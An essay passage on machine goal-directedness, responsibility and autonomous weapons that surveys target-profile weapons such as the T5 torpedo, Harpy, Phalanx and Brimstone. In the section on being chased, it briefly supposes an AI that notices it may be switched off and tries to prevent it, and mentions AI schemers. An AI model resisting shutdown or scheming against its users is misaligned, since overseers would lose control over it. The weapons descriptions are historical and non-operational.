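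The torpedo example helps Taylor less than it seems to. Feedback keeps the torpedo heading for the ship, but after contact the fuse detonates the warhead with no further correction. By the 1943 criterion, the torpedo's goal is to reach the ship, and destroying the ship is the goal of the navy that fired it. But this distinction also supports Taylor's suspicion about human purposes, since people who call the torpedo a ship-killer are describing what the navy wants.

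Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections the same year, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They asked readers to picture a car following a man along a road in order to run him down, a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices, reprints. The car could be controlled by a driver or by sensors and mechanical controls, and in both cases the man can expect it to swerve when he does. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference the type of control would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour, and plainly thought there was none.

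*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) reports their second argument. Someone could design a weapon that, contrary to the designer's intentions, is organised so as to kill innocent people. If the weapon got its goal only from the designer's intentions, its goal would be the harmless one the designer had in mind, and that goal could not explain why the weapon keeps turning toward the wrong people.

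The comparison with the car works for the chase but not much beyond it, because it covers only a few seconds of steering. A human driver might recognise the man as his brother, lose his nerve, or stop because a policeman has appeared. The automatic car will do none of these things unless somebody has designed it to.

### Jonas, and what a torpedo lacks

In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas drew his main distinction between serving a purpose and having one. A torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it. To have a purpose of its own, Jonas thought, it would need more than a sensor connected to a rudder. An animal also wants things, because its body must keep taking in food and air to survive. Nothing is at stake for a torpedo, which destroys itself when it succeeds. Nahas quotes Jonas's complaint that the vocabulary of Wiener's school was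 "intentionally ambiguous and metaphorical", which made it easy to confuse a machine's purpose with its maker's.

Several recent writers hold versions of this view. Nahas argues that every goal must originate in an agent, and that machines' goals come from people. He cites the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that the naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the target. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, ground goals in the way a living system maintains itself. They require, among other things, that a genuinely goal-directed system start the action in relation to a goal and compensate for disturbances along the way. A homing missile compensates for disturbances very well, but the pilot starts the action. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues from the physics of living things that only they, and not digital simulations of agents,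 generate their own motivation.

Jonas seems right that a missile wants nothing. But Mayr's remark holds only while the torpedo goes where the officer meant it to go. It might instead turn toward a hospital ship and follow it through every change of course. The officer did not determine that target, and saying that the torpedo has no goal does not explain the pursuit. To describe this behavior, we need some notion of a goal that belongs to the torpedo's steering and not to the officer, even if it involves no wanting.

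### Two views of goals without minds

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered an account of goals that does not require consciousness, in essays from 1971 onward and in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the state of every part. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its makers designed it to, as people do with an alarm clock. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if its behaviour can be predicted reliably and well from the intentional stance. He recognised that almost anything can pass a lax version of this test. One could say that a lectern wants to stay where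 it is and believes that it is already there. But this adds nothing to what everyone could predict without it, so there is no reason to treat the lectern as an agent.

The crew of a bomber being chased by a missile have good reason to take the intentional stance toward it. They can't calculate the currents in its circuits and may not know which model it is, but if they assume it wants to hit them, they can correctly predict that it will turn when they turn. However, the same assumption would lead them to predict that the missile will ignore a flare, since a rational pursuer of bombers would. To predict that it will follow the flare, they need to take the design stance, with some knowledge of how the seeker works, or revise the desire or belief they ascribed to the missile.

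The American philosopher John Searle thought that Dennett's test confused a manner of speaking with a fact. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he said that "I am thirsty" describes a real mental state, while calling an unwatered lawn thirsty describes it as if it had one, and nobody takes that literally. He argued that if a useful description were enough to give something a goal, water running downhill would count as trying to reach the bottom by cleverly choosing its route. He treated words and pictures as a third case, which really are about things, but only because people use them that way. On his view, the missile's desire for the bomber is an as-if desire, and a written target profile has only the meaning its writers give it.

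Dennett denied Searle's claim that a further fact separates real desires from as-if ones. Their disagreement is about the nature of minds, and observing missiles is unlikely to settle it. The bomber's crew should release flares whoever is right. The answer matters more to a court, which would not try something that has only as-if desires, such as a lawn that "wants" water.

### The argument from being chased

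The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, disputes the idea that machines can't have goals in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*. It argues that a heat-seeking missile has a goal in a narrow sense, because the simplest explanation of its behaviour is a goal to hit a target. Someone chased by the missile would have reason to worry about that goal whether or not the missile felt any sense of purpose.

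It is hard to deny that a homing missile can be dangerous without being conscious. Its goal makes it harder to escape, though an unguided shell with no goal can kill just as surely. A man who sees where a shell will land can run somewhere else, but when he runs from a homing missile, it corrects its course. That correction needs a sensor, a comparison and a way to steer, none of which has to involve experience.

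The argument does not show that all goals are alike. The missile has a single goal for less than a minute or so of flight. It cannot drop one method and devise another, weigh one goal against another, or notice that someone is about to switch it off and try to prevent it. People can do all of these things, and so can some software to varying degrees, which is why the institute is more concerned about highly capable AI than about missiles. The missile alone is no evidence that a system with a goal will also look for ways around its users, because that requires searching among possible actions. Kiefer thinks the lack of inner motivation even makes present kinds of AI less likely to become successful schemers, though nothing about missiles could confirm or refute that.

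A missile can be dangerous without being conscious, but consciousness might still change what a weapon does. A weapon that could feel pity or fear might behave differently from one that could not, just as these feelings sometimes change how human soldiers act.

### Which goal the missile has

The institute's phrase "a goal to hit a target" doesn't specify what counts as the target. The pilot's missile might have the goal of hitting this bomber, of hitting any aircraft, or of keeping a hot spot in the centre of its view. All three goals lead to the same flight if the bomber is the only warm thing in the sky, but the flights can differ once something else appears.

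| What is in view | Goal: this bomber | Goal: any aircraft | Goal: a centred hot spot | What an early heat-seeking missile tends to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bomber alone | Follows it | Follows it | Follows it | Follows it |
| The bomber and a hotter airliner | Stays on the bomber | Could follow either | Turns to the airliner | May turn to the airliner |
| The bomber and a bright flare | Stays on the bomber | Stays on the bomber | Turns to the flare | Usually turns to the flare |

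This seems to favour the hot spot, and so does the work of the American control theorist William Powers. In the papers collected in *Living Control Systems* (1989), Powers argued that behaviour is the control of perceptual input, meaning that an animal acts to keep what it senses close to some preferred value. On this account, the missile controls a reading in its own seeker, and a bomber is only the usual cause of that reading.

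A missile that follows a flare could still have the goal of hitting aircraft. It may have followed the flare because the flare's signal passed for an aircraft's, much as a hunter who wants a real duck may shoot at a wooden one by mistake. This explanation predicts exactly the same flight as the explanation that the missile's goal was to reach a hot spot. Once an explanation can include mistakes, a reader can make almost any goal fit the behaviour. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an online essay, describes a robot that starts shooting yellow objects instead of blue ones. One imaginary adviser explains that the robot only ever cared about status, and another decides that it contains two agents, one opposed to each colour.

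Tugby traces how philosophers have tried to avoid this by defining goal-directedness more strictly. On the theory he examines, a system is directed toward an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points and corrects for disturbances on the way. His examples are a heat-seeking missile and a falcon. But this definition requires success, so it excludes missiles that miss, as most of the Sidewinders that American crews fired over Vietnam did. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a related difficulty in 1963 with the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. An observer can't tell from the crouching alone whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or a bird.

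The natural way to repair the definition is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. A crouching cat was after a mouse if it would have chased a mouse had one appeared. But it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, and Scheffler doubted that this made cream the goal of its crouching. The test can also miss a real goal, since a cat waiting for a mouse may abandon it if the owner arrives with salmon at that moment. The definition therefore needs a clause about obstacles, such as "it would have caught the mouse if nothing had interfered". Tugby objects that nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance, and that if an obstacle is simply whatever prevents the outcome, the clause is trivially true.

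A flare that draws a heat-seeking missile away from a bomber illustrates this difficulty. If the missile's goal is the bomber, the flare is an obstacle, and we should work out what the missile would do without it. If the goal is any hot spot, the missile has reached its goal by hitting the flare. So we can't decide whether the flare is interference without already knowing the goal, which the test was meant to reveal.

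### Mistakes and misrepresentation

Philosophers of mind call this the problem of misrepresentation. If a state inside an animal or machine is about something, it must also be able to be wrong about that thing, and it is hard to say what makes it wrong. Fred Dretske's 1986 essay *Misrepresentation* uses the example of some northern-hemisphere bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's magnetic field. The bacteria swim down along the field, away from surface water whose oxygen poisons them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into that water. Their internal magnets are then wrong if they represent the direction of safe water, but accurate if they represent only the local magnetic field.

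In Jerry Fodor's version of the difficulty, if a signal occurs both when there is an engine and when there is a flare, one can say that it means "engine or flare". The signal is then never wrong, and the missile never makes a mistake. A popular answer is that a signal means whatever its function is to indicate, and that this function depends on why the mechanism exists. Natural selection determines the function in animals, and designers determine it in missiles. On this view, a seeker that follows a flare has misrepresented it, because the designers built the seeker to find aircraft.

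Dennett objected that function is not always so definite. He described an American vending machine, built to accept quarters, that somebody moves to Panama because it also accepts a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting the Panamanian coin was an error in the United States but is the machine's function in Panama, although nothing inside it has changed. Similarly, if an air force fired its old missiles at flares for target practice, a missile that followed the flare would be performing its function.

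Dennett also thought that a richer connection to the world makes it clearer what a machine's states are about. A bare thermostat could regulate a room, a boiler or, with suitable attachments, the speed of a car, so its states are hardly about rooms. Each extra sensor reduces the number of situations the device would fit. By this reasoning, "aircraft" describes the goal of a modern seeker that compares wavelengths and measures outlines much better than it describes the goal of a spinning disc. "This bomber" would still be too specific, because another bomber of the same type would produce the same readings from the same angle.

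People need both descriptions of the missile. An engineer who wants to predict where it will fly needs to know what its steering responds to, which is a certain kind of heat. Someone who wants to say that the missile went wrong needs a standard for what it should have done, and that standard has to come from its designers or users.

### Two attempts to measure goals

Computer scientists have tried to put these ideas in mathematical form. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A policy is the rule that connects what a system senses to what it does. The method uses a causal diagram that includes both events, such as a movement of the fins, and the rules that govern them. An investigator changes one rule, for example how the fins affect the flight,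 and checks whether the system's policy changes in response.

A finished heat-seeking missile fails this test. If somebody reversed the connections to its fins, the seeker would go on sending the same commands, and the missile would turn away from the heat. The missile changes course when a bomber turns, but its policy stays fixed. The missile and its engineers together do count as an agent, because the engineers would have wired the seeker differently if they had known that the fins would work in reverse. Mayr would probably have welcomed this result, since it places the adaptable part of the system among people. For a drone whose steering rule comes from training on examples, the training process plays part of the engineers' role, because training with reversed controls would produce a different rule.

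MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat the matter as one of degree, in a way close to Dennett's. They ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision, their measure comes to

G(U) = the largest value, over β, of the average of log₂ [ p(action) ÷ (1 ÷ n) ]

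- U is the goal under test, written as a score for each outcome.
- n is the number of actions available, so 1 ÷ n is the chance of guessing the action.
- p(action) is the probability of the action for an imaginary system that has the same sensor readings, pursues U, and is otherwise as random as possible.
- β sets how strictly the imaginary system pursues U. The measure uses whichever value fits the real system best.

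Suppose a missile can steer only left or right, and steers toward the brighter of two heat sources 95% of the time. For the goal "reach the brightest source", the best p is 0.95 for a turn toward that source and 0.05 for a turn away. With base-2 logarithms, the measure is 0.95 × log₂(0.95 ÷ 0.5) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.71 bits out of a possible 1.

The score is lower for the goal "reach the bomber" if a brighter flare sometimes burns on the other side. If a flare burns 10% of the time, and the seeker receives the two sources separately and could in principle tell them apart, the missile steers toward the bomber 86% of the time and the score falls to 0.42 bits. If flares burn half of the time, it steers toward the bomber exactly half of the time and the score is zero.

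The result is different for a seeker that detects only the direction of the strongest heat. If flares appear in one moment out of ten, even a perfect pursuer of bombers with only this information would steer toward the heat, because the heat usually comes from a bomber. The goals of pursuing bombers and pursuing heat then both score 0.71 bits. Only a better sensor or a different mix of test conditions would remove this ambiguity, which is the one that troubled Scheffler. A high score for the intended goal may therefore reflect only how rarely the tests included anything other than the intended target.

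None of these calculations depends on whether a system has experiences, so a missile, a mouse and a person could all receive scores. This is useful for prediction, but it also means that no score could show that a system deserves blame.

### Blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow described an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender, and asked who should be tried for the war crime. The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes attack the wrong people, and if it has learned from its own experience, they could not have predicted what it would do. The commanding officer sent it on the mission but did not choose this target or control the choice. The machine did choose, but Sparrow thought that punishing something requires being able to make it suffer,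 and he could not see how anyone could make a machine suffer. He held that fighting justly requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong because no one can be. Philosophers now call this absence of anyone to hold responsible the responsibility gap.

Sparrow's argument depends on consciousness only at the last step. Having goals in the narrow sense does not make a missile punishable, because withdrawing it from service does not harm it. The other steps depend on how well people can control and predict the weapon, so they apply only weakly to the heat-seeking missile, which follows fixed rules and is fired at a target the pilot picked. If the pilot fired with an airliner in the seeker's view, she can be held responsible, and so can a manufacturer that concealed a known fault.

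Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that engineers already deal with machines that sometimes kill. When a bridge falls down, people ask whether it met the authorities' standard. If it did not, the builders are to blame, but if it did, there may be no one to blame for a death. They think the same can hold for robots if the tolerated level of error is low enough and the risk to civilians is fair. This shifts much of the responsibility to those who set the standard. The argument is less convincing when a state sets its own standard and most of the people at risk live in another country.

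In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim that the commander lacks control. A commander can control whether a harm happens without controlling each step that leads to it, much as an officer who gives orders to soldiers does. If the commander could have kept the weapon on the ground, and could have expected that sending it would put surrendering soldiers at risk, he is answerable for the result. This reply works best when the commander knows the risk. It leaves a smaller responsibility gap when a weapon with a good record does something nobody had reason to expect. In those cases, states can still pay compensation and withdraw the weapon, but victims who want to hold someone guilty may have no one to hold guilty.

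### Mercy

Soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law allows them to kill. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, recalled an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man had not surrendered, so he was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. The man now looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

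A missile can't do this, both because it feels nothing and because its seeker can't detect trousers. A designer could in principle give a weapon with a camera a rule to spare men who are holding up their trousers, and the rule would save the man just as Orwell's decision did. But the designer would have to think of it beforehand, whereas Orwell responded to something no one had told him to look for. It mattered to him because he knew from his own life what it is like to be in that position. We don't know whether a machine without experience could ever match this in its behaviour. Until one does, the practical way to keep mercy possible is to let a person see the target and call off the attack.

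The same inner life also leads soldiers to kill prisoners out of rage or fire in panic. Heyns, the UN investigator whose 2013 report called for a pause in the development of such weapons, granted that robots would not act out of revenge or fear. A weapon without feelings has neither mercy nor malice, and whether losing the mercy matters more than losing the malice depends on how often soldiers act on each. We can't tell from Orwell's story how often soldiers show mercy, only that they sometimes do.

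### Dignity

Some critics hold that it is worse to be killed by a machine's decision than by a person's, even if the attack is lawful and no less accurate. Heyns made this argument in his report, and the philosopher Peter Asaro made a version of it in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). They reason that a decision to kill should come from someone who understands what a human life is worth and has considered whether to take this one. A machine can compare a person with a profile, but it doesn't know what death is. In their view, letting it decide treats the person as an object, which violates his dignity even if he never learns how the decision was made.

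Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, replied in a 2016 essay that the dignity argument against autonomous weapons would also apply to older weapons. Gunners who shell a distant trench know nothing about the individuals in it, and someone who buries a mine does not know who will step on it. It is also unclear whether a soldier killed by an enemy who despises him dies with more dignity than one killed by a robot. Amanda Sharkey, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), accepts that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several senses of the word, but she finds that other weapons do too and advises opponents not to rely on this argument alone.

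A defender of the argument can point out that an autonomous weapon that attacks people kills individuals nobody has considered even when it works perfectly. If the pilot's missile strays to an airliner, nobody has considered the passengers' lives either, but everyone involved regards this as a failure. Shells and mines can also kill people nobody has considered when they work as intended, so a consistent defender may have to condemn some uses of those too.

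Under the dignity argument, a human being must consider the people a weapon targets, and a conscious machine might not meet that requirement. A commander who switches on a weapon against "armed men in this valley" has considered a description but not any of the men who fit it.

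## Weapons that choose among targets by a stored description

Some weapons are launched with only a stored description of a target, called a target profile, and an area to search. They attack whatever they find there that fits the profile. By contrast, a pilot firing a heat-seeking missile first points it at one source of heat. In the weapons described here, people fix the profile before launch, and nothing the weapon senses afterwards changes it. The people who launch such a weapon may not know how many objects in the area fit the profile, or which of them the weapon will hit.

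### Torpedoes and mines that home on sound

An acoustic torpedo uses underwater microphones to steer toward the noise of a ship's propellers. Germany and the United States developed such torpedoes at almost the same time during the Second World War. Three German submarines took the first German model, the T4, to sea in March 1943. The T5 replaced it in August, and from September German crews used it widely in the North Atlantic against merchant ships and their escorts.

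The T5 could run for 5,700 metres at 24 knots, which gave it less than eight minutes to reach a ship. The submarine's captain chose when and in which direction to fire it, usually with a particular ship in mind. But if another ship nearby was louder, the torpedo could turn toward that one instead. Its profile was little more than "a loud propeller", which could fit a destroyer, a freighter with a civilian crew or a neutral ship.

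The British soon had a decoy called Foxer, one or two noisemakers that a ship towed several hundred metres behind it. They were far louder than the propellers, so the torpedo circled them until it ran out of fuel. The noise also drowned out the ship's sonar, which made the submarine harder for the crew to find. German engineers designed another torpedo, the T11, to cope with Foxer, but the war ended before they had finished testing it. They could not describe their own submarine in terms of sound, so they made the T11 run straight for 400 metres, clear of the submarine that had fired it, before it began to home.

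The US Navy's CAPTOR ("encapsulated torpedo"), in service from 1979 to 2001, extended the wait from minutes to months. An aircraft, ship or submarine laid the mine, a container anchored in deep water with a homing torpedo inside. Its sonar only listened. When the sound of a passing vessel matched the profile of a submarine, the container released the torpedo, which could travel about 7 kilometres. The VP-4 Association, a group named after a US Navy patrol squadron, says on its page *Mk 60 CAPTOR Mine* that the mine had enough computing power to distinguish submarines from surface ships, and that its torpedo attacked "submerged targets only".

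That restriction protected nearly all civilians at sea, since very few of them travel underwater. Some accounts say the mine could also recognise friendly submarines, but the VP-4 Association mentions only that it could distinguish submarines from ships. The navy planned to lay a barrier of these mines between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to stop Soviet submarines from reaching the Atlantic. It would have decided to attack weeks or months before any submarine arrived, and the sound of a submarine would not have indicated whether the war was still going on.

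### The Harpy and radars

Israel designed the Harpy, a loitering munition, to attack air-defence radars. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traces it to the 1982 war in Lebanon, when Israeli forces used decoy drones and anti-radiation missiles with great success against air defences. An anti-radiation missile normally flies at a radar its operator has already picked, whereas the Harpy's operators pick an area rather than a particular radar.

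Before launch, operators enter a route or a set of coordinates. The Harpy flies to the area and switches on a receiver that detects radar transmissions. When it receives a signal that fits its profile, it dives at the source and explodes. Loitering munitions of this type may also carry rules that rank one kind of radar above another, and move on to secondary targets if the preferred kind does not appear. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target.

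Loitering makes it harder for a radar crew to escape by switching off. A crew can keep its radar off for the minute or so a missile needs to arrive, but the newer Harpy NG can stay in the air for nine hours. An air-defence unit that keeps its radar off that long can hardly defend anything.

SIPRI found only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets without further human action, all of them Israeli. Their fully autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for radars. Against targets such as armoured vehicles, operators preferred a mode in which a person watches through the weapon's camera and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used this mode in April 2016, when it struck six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers, with the Harop, a weapon related to the Harpy. A fixed profile for buses could not have distinguished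 the volunteers from commuters, and even a person watching through the camera would probably have needed other information to do so.

The US Air Force spent years developing LOCAAS, a small winged munition that would have searched for targets on its own, but cancelled it in 2007. SIPRI reports that the reasons included cost, technical problems and the air force's reluctance to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

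### Ship defences in automatic mode

Once an anti-ship missile is within reach of a ship's guns, it is only seconds from impact. Phalanx, the US Navy gun that can search and fire without operator input, therefore has an automatic mode. SIPRI lists three tests that its control system applies to each object on its radar:

- The object must be getting closer.
- Its predicted path must lead to the ship.
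- Its speed must lie between a lower and an upper limit, which the crew can adjust.

If several objects match the stored description, guns of this type generally fire at the most imminent threat first. A commander decides when to switch the system on, and an operator watches it and can stop it.

These tests check only how an object is moving, so an aircraft that flew straight at the ship at the right speed would also pass them. Larger air defences such as Patriot often carry equipment that sends a radio query to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. SIPRI notes that this equipment is uncommon on close-in guns and can only confirm friends, because an airliner and an enemy bomber may both fail to reply. Crews of air-defence systems generally reduce the risk of firing on civilian or friendly aircraft by loading their flight paths into the system and marking out zones where it is safe to fire.

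At sea, Phalanx can fire on fast attack boats as well as incoming projectiles, but Centurion, the army's land-based version, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI thinks this is mainly because stray fire and mistaken targets are more dangerous on land.

### Munitions that search for armoured vehicles

In the 1980s NATO expected to face tens of thousands of Soviet armoured vehicles. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, member states wanted weapons that could destroy hundreds of them an hour, far too many for crews to aim at one by one.

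The American answer included the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that scatters 40 small projectiles over an area a few hundred metres across. Each projectile spins as it falls, sweeping its infrared sensor across the ground. When the sensor detects heat in a pattern like a vehicle's, the projectile fires a slug of metal down at the source. A warm lorry can fit the pattern, and a tank may not if its engine is cold. A projectile that finds no target within seconds is meant to destroy itself. The aircrew release the bomb over what they judge to be a group of enemy vehicles, but they don't assign the projectiles to particular vehicles.

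Britain's answer, Brimstone, came too late for the Cold War. The government ordered it in 1996, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) brought it into service in March 2005. The designers started from Hellfire, an American missile that needs someone to keep a laser beam on the target until impact. The RAF wanted its jets to fire and leave, so Brimstone carried its own radar.

*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by a squadron's weapons leader, describes how the original version works. The crew supply an expected target position, the distances at which the search starts and stops, the distance at which the missile destroys itself, and an attack mode. After launch, the missile flies to the start of the search area, where its radar begins scanning from side to side across the ground ahead. The missile's own movement carries the scan forward. The radar works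 at 94 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 3 millimetres, which is short enough for a small antenna to pick out some detail in an echo.

A computer compares the echoes with its profile of armoured vehicles, which covers tanks, troop carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence vehicles. If an echo fits, the missile tracks it to impact. If no echo fits before the search ends, the missile flies on and destroys itself.

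The attack mode determines how several missiles share the targets. In a point attack, they all search the same area. In a column attack, each missile targets a vehicle at a different place in the line, such as the first, second or third. In an area attack, each missile searches its own area. A jet could carry 12 missiles, so a crew could attack 12 vehicles without picking out any of them.

*Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* quotes an analyst named Bronk, who says the missiles "communicate between each other" to avoid hitting the same target twice. This is doubtful for the original version, because Mulholland lists a data link among future improvements, and the modes he describes divide the targets by rules fixed at launch, so the missiles don't need to exchange messages.

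The same missile can be an ordinary homing weapon or one that selects its target, depending on how the crew use it. Think Defence, a British website, quotes an RAF description of two modes. In direct mode, the pilot picks the target through a sight. In indirect mode, the aircraft launches the missile when the crew can't see the targets or their position.

The RAF fired 22 missiles at stationary and moving targets in its 2005 trials, and 21 hit. This very good result measures how reliably the missile hits an armoured vehicle that is present, but Mulholland gives no figures for how often it left other vehicles alone.

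### Why British forces had a person mark the target

When Brimstone entered service, British forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, who had few or no armoured vehicles and moved among civilians. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reported that the missile's radar and fire-and-forget use had challenged military planners from the start, and in 2011 it called the original seeker "incompatible with the rules of engagement" for those conflicts. These rules, which are a force's orders about when it may fire, required a person to watch the engagement until impact, according to Defense Media Network.

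The RAF issued an urgent requirement in 2007, according to both Lake's *Brimstone proves a sure-fire success* and CSIS, a research institute in Washington. The requirement was for a precise weapon, with a "man-in-the-loop", that could hit fixed and fast-moving targets even under restrictive rules. The manufacturer, MBDA, kept the radar in existing missiles and added a laser seeker in the nose, and the new Dual Mode Brimstone entered service in 2008.

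In its laser mode, someone in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target, and the missile steers toward the reflected spot. If a child runs up to the target and there is still time, the person can move the spot to empty ground while the missile is in flight. The spot is still a proxy for the intended target, since the missile would also follow it onto the wrong house. But a person controls the spot and can respond to things that aren't in any profile.

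Defense Media Network explains the need for this by saying that a school bus full of children has "pretty much the same microwave signature" as a pickup truck full of insurgents. SIPRI's account is more favourable, saying that the missile targets only armoured vehicles and can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings. Both accounts could be roughly right, and the original Brimstone could have worked as designed but still been useless for these wars. A radar may be able to tell a tank from a bus, but that is little help to a crew whose enemy drives pickups. If they widened the target profile to include pickups, it would also match much of the civilian traffic.

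SIPRI also says that the dual-mode missile has no human-in-the-loop mode, although it mentions the optional laser. MBDA's *Brimstone datasheet* (2023) lists three modes, and SIPRI's description fits only the third. The first mode uses the laser alone, for static targets that reflect radar poorly. The second combines laser and radar, for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. The third is still fire-and-forget and is used against several targets at once.

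The RAF first used radar-guided salvoes in combat on 15 September 2011, near Sebha in the Libyan desert. Until then it had fired the missiles singly, with laser guidance. NATO had found a large concentration of armoured vehicles belonging to Muammar Gaddafi's forces, who were reportedly shelling civilians. Lake writes that two Tornado jets launched 24 of the original missiles. *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, a British government news story from the next day, reports that observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire and that others were "most likely destroyed or severely damaged". The assessment was still incomplete, so these numbers don't give a hit rate. The story also doesn't mention whether any civilian vehicles were nearby.

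Defense Media Network reports a 98% success rate for more than 120 Brimstones fired in Libya. It does not separate the missiles that a person guided from those that searched for targets on their own, so the figure doesn't measure how well the original mode selects targets.

British commanders ruled out the autonomous mode where the profile could not distinguish fighters from civilians, but used it once they had found a mass of armour in the desert. According to Bronk, experts believe that Britain has since supplied the first variant to Ukraine, where the enemy again has tanks.

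### What a fixed profile can specify

The weapons differ most in how closely their profiles match what people meant to attack, and in how long they keep searching.

| Weapon | Sensor | Profile that triggers the attack | Area and time | What people decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 torpedo | Underwater microphones | Loud propeller noise | A run of 5.7 km, under 8 minutes | The moment, the direction and usually a ship |
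| CAPTOR | Listening sonar | Sound of a submerged submarine | About 7 km around the mine, for weeks or months | Where and when to lay it |
| Harpy | Radar receiver | Transmissions from listed radars | A set area, for hours | The area, the route and the list |
| Sensor Fuzed Weapon | Infrared detector | Heat like a vehicle's | A few hundred metres, for seconds | The group of vehicles and the release point |
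| Phalanx, automatic mode | Radar | Approach on a collision path within speed limits | Close to the ship, while switched on | When to switch it on, and the speed limits |
| Brimstone, radar mode | 94 GHz radar | Echo like an armoured vehicle's | A set strip of ground, for less than a minute | The search area, self-destruct distance and attack mode |

"A radar that is transmitting" is easier to specify than "an enemy tank" because a radar has to transmit to work, and engineers can record and store the frequency and pulse pattern of its signal in advance. These change little with the weather or the weapon's direction of approach. They are also closely tied to the reason for the attack, since the radar is dangerous because it transmits. A radar that switches off no longer fits the profile, but it can't guide missiles either.

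A tank doesn't have to emit a signal, so a weapon may have to recognise it by its radar echo or heat. Both change with the angle of view and are altered by mud, nets and trees, and the heat also depends on whether the engine has been running. A stored description loose enough to match the tank under all these conditions will also match some tractors and lorries. Neither heat nor a radar echo can reveal which side the crew is on, and opposing sides may use the same model, as Russia and Ukraine have with the T-72.

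Radars can also be hard to tell apart by a stored description. The Harpy NG covers frequencies from 0.8 to 18 gigahertz, a range that includes the radars of airports and merchant ships, so its profile has to rely on finer details of the signal. Two armies may also own the same model of radar, just as they may own the same tank. With both kinds of weapon, people try to limit attacks to the enemy by choosing an area where they believe only the enemy has such equipment.

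Neither profile can include an exception for nearby civilians. The Harpy's receiver picks up the same transmission whether the radar stands in an empty field or next to a school, so any fixed rule applied to that signal would give the same result in both places. To include the exception, the designers would have to add a sensor whose readings change when civilians are present.

Brimstone's radar can detect some objects near a target, such as a bus next to a tank, because they produce their own echoes. But people reflect far less than armour, and those inside a house or cellar may not show up at all. Even a sensor that found every person would not show which of them were civilians. A ban on attacks near civilians would not quite match the law either, since the rule of proportionality permits some attacks that endanger them. An attack might be justified against a tank about to fire on a crowded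 shelter but not against a broken-down tank in a village, even if both had the same profile and the same number of people beside them.

### The reply that such weapons are old

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that armed forces have used fixed profiles for decades with little trouble because they used them where few civilians could be mistaken for targets. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. It expected a large majority of states and experts to find most existing systems unproblematic, but suggested that states discuss when using loitering munitions would be unlawful or unacceptable, since these are offensive weapons already in use. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, partly agrees. Its paper *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* describes the older systems as mostly defensive, often fixed in place and close to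 their operators, with profiles that limited what they could attack.

The same target profile can produce a much higher share of mistaken matches in one setting than in another. Suppose the profile fits 95% of tanks and 1% of other vehicles. In a stretch of desert with 50 tanks and five lorries, it will fit about 47 tanks and almost certainly no lorries. On a busy road with one tank and 500 civilian vehicles, it will probably fit the tank and about five civilian vehicles, so more than 80% of its matches will be mistakes.

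This is a good argument for using a particular weapon in a particular place, but a weaker one for the whole class. Many of these weapons have been in service for decades and seen little combat. CAPTOR was built for a war that never happened, and the RAF had owned Brimstone for six years before it first fired a radar-guided salvo at an enemy. German submarines did use the T5 in combat, firing it into convoys full of merchant sailors. Someone also has to check that a sea or a desert has few civilians before each use, because that is true only at certain times and places.

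Weapons aimed at people are harder to defend in this way. SIPRI describes three sentry guns, two South Korean and one Israeli, that detect people mainly by heat and movement and can't distinguish a soldier from a civilian. Some lawyers argue that a fully autonomous sentry would still be lawful in a place where nobody could reasonably expect civilians, such as the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to carry out every step by itself, but prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. The company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire, and it told the BBC in 2015 that every customer was using that mode.

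## Weapons that recognise targets from training examples

The crew of a warship can read and change the speed limits that Phalanx applies to incoming objects. Nobody can do this with the target profile of a drone that recognises vehicles in its camera picture, because a computer derived that profile from examples, often thousands of them.

### How training produces a target profile

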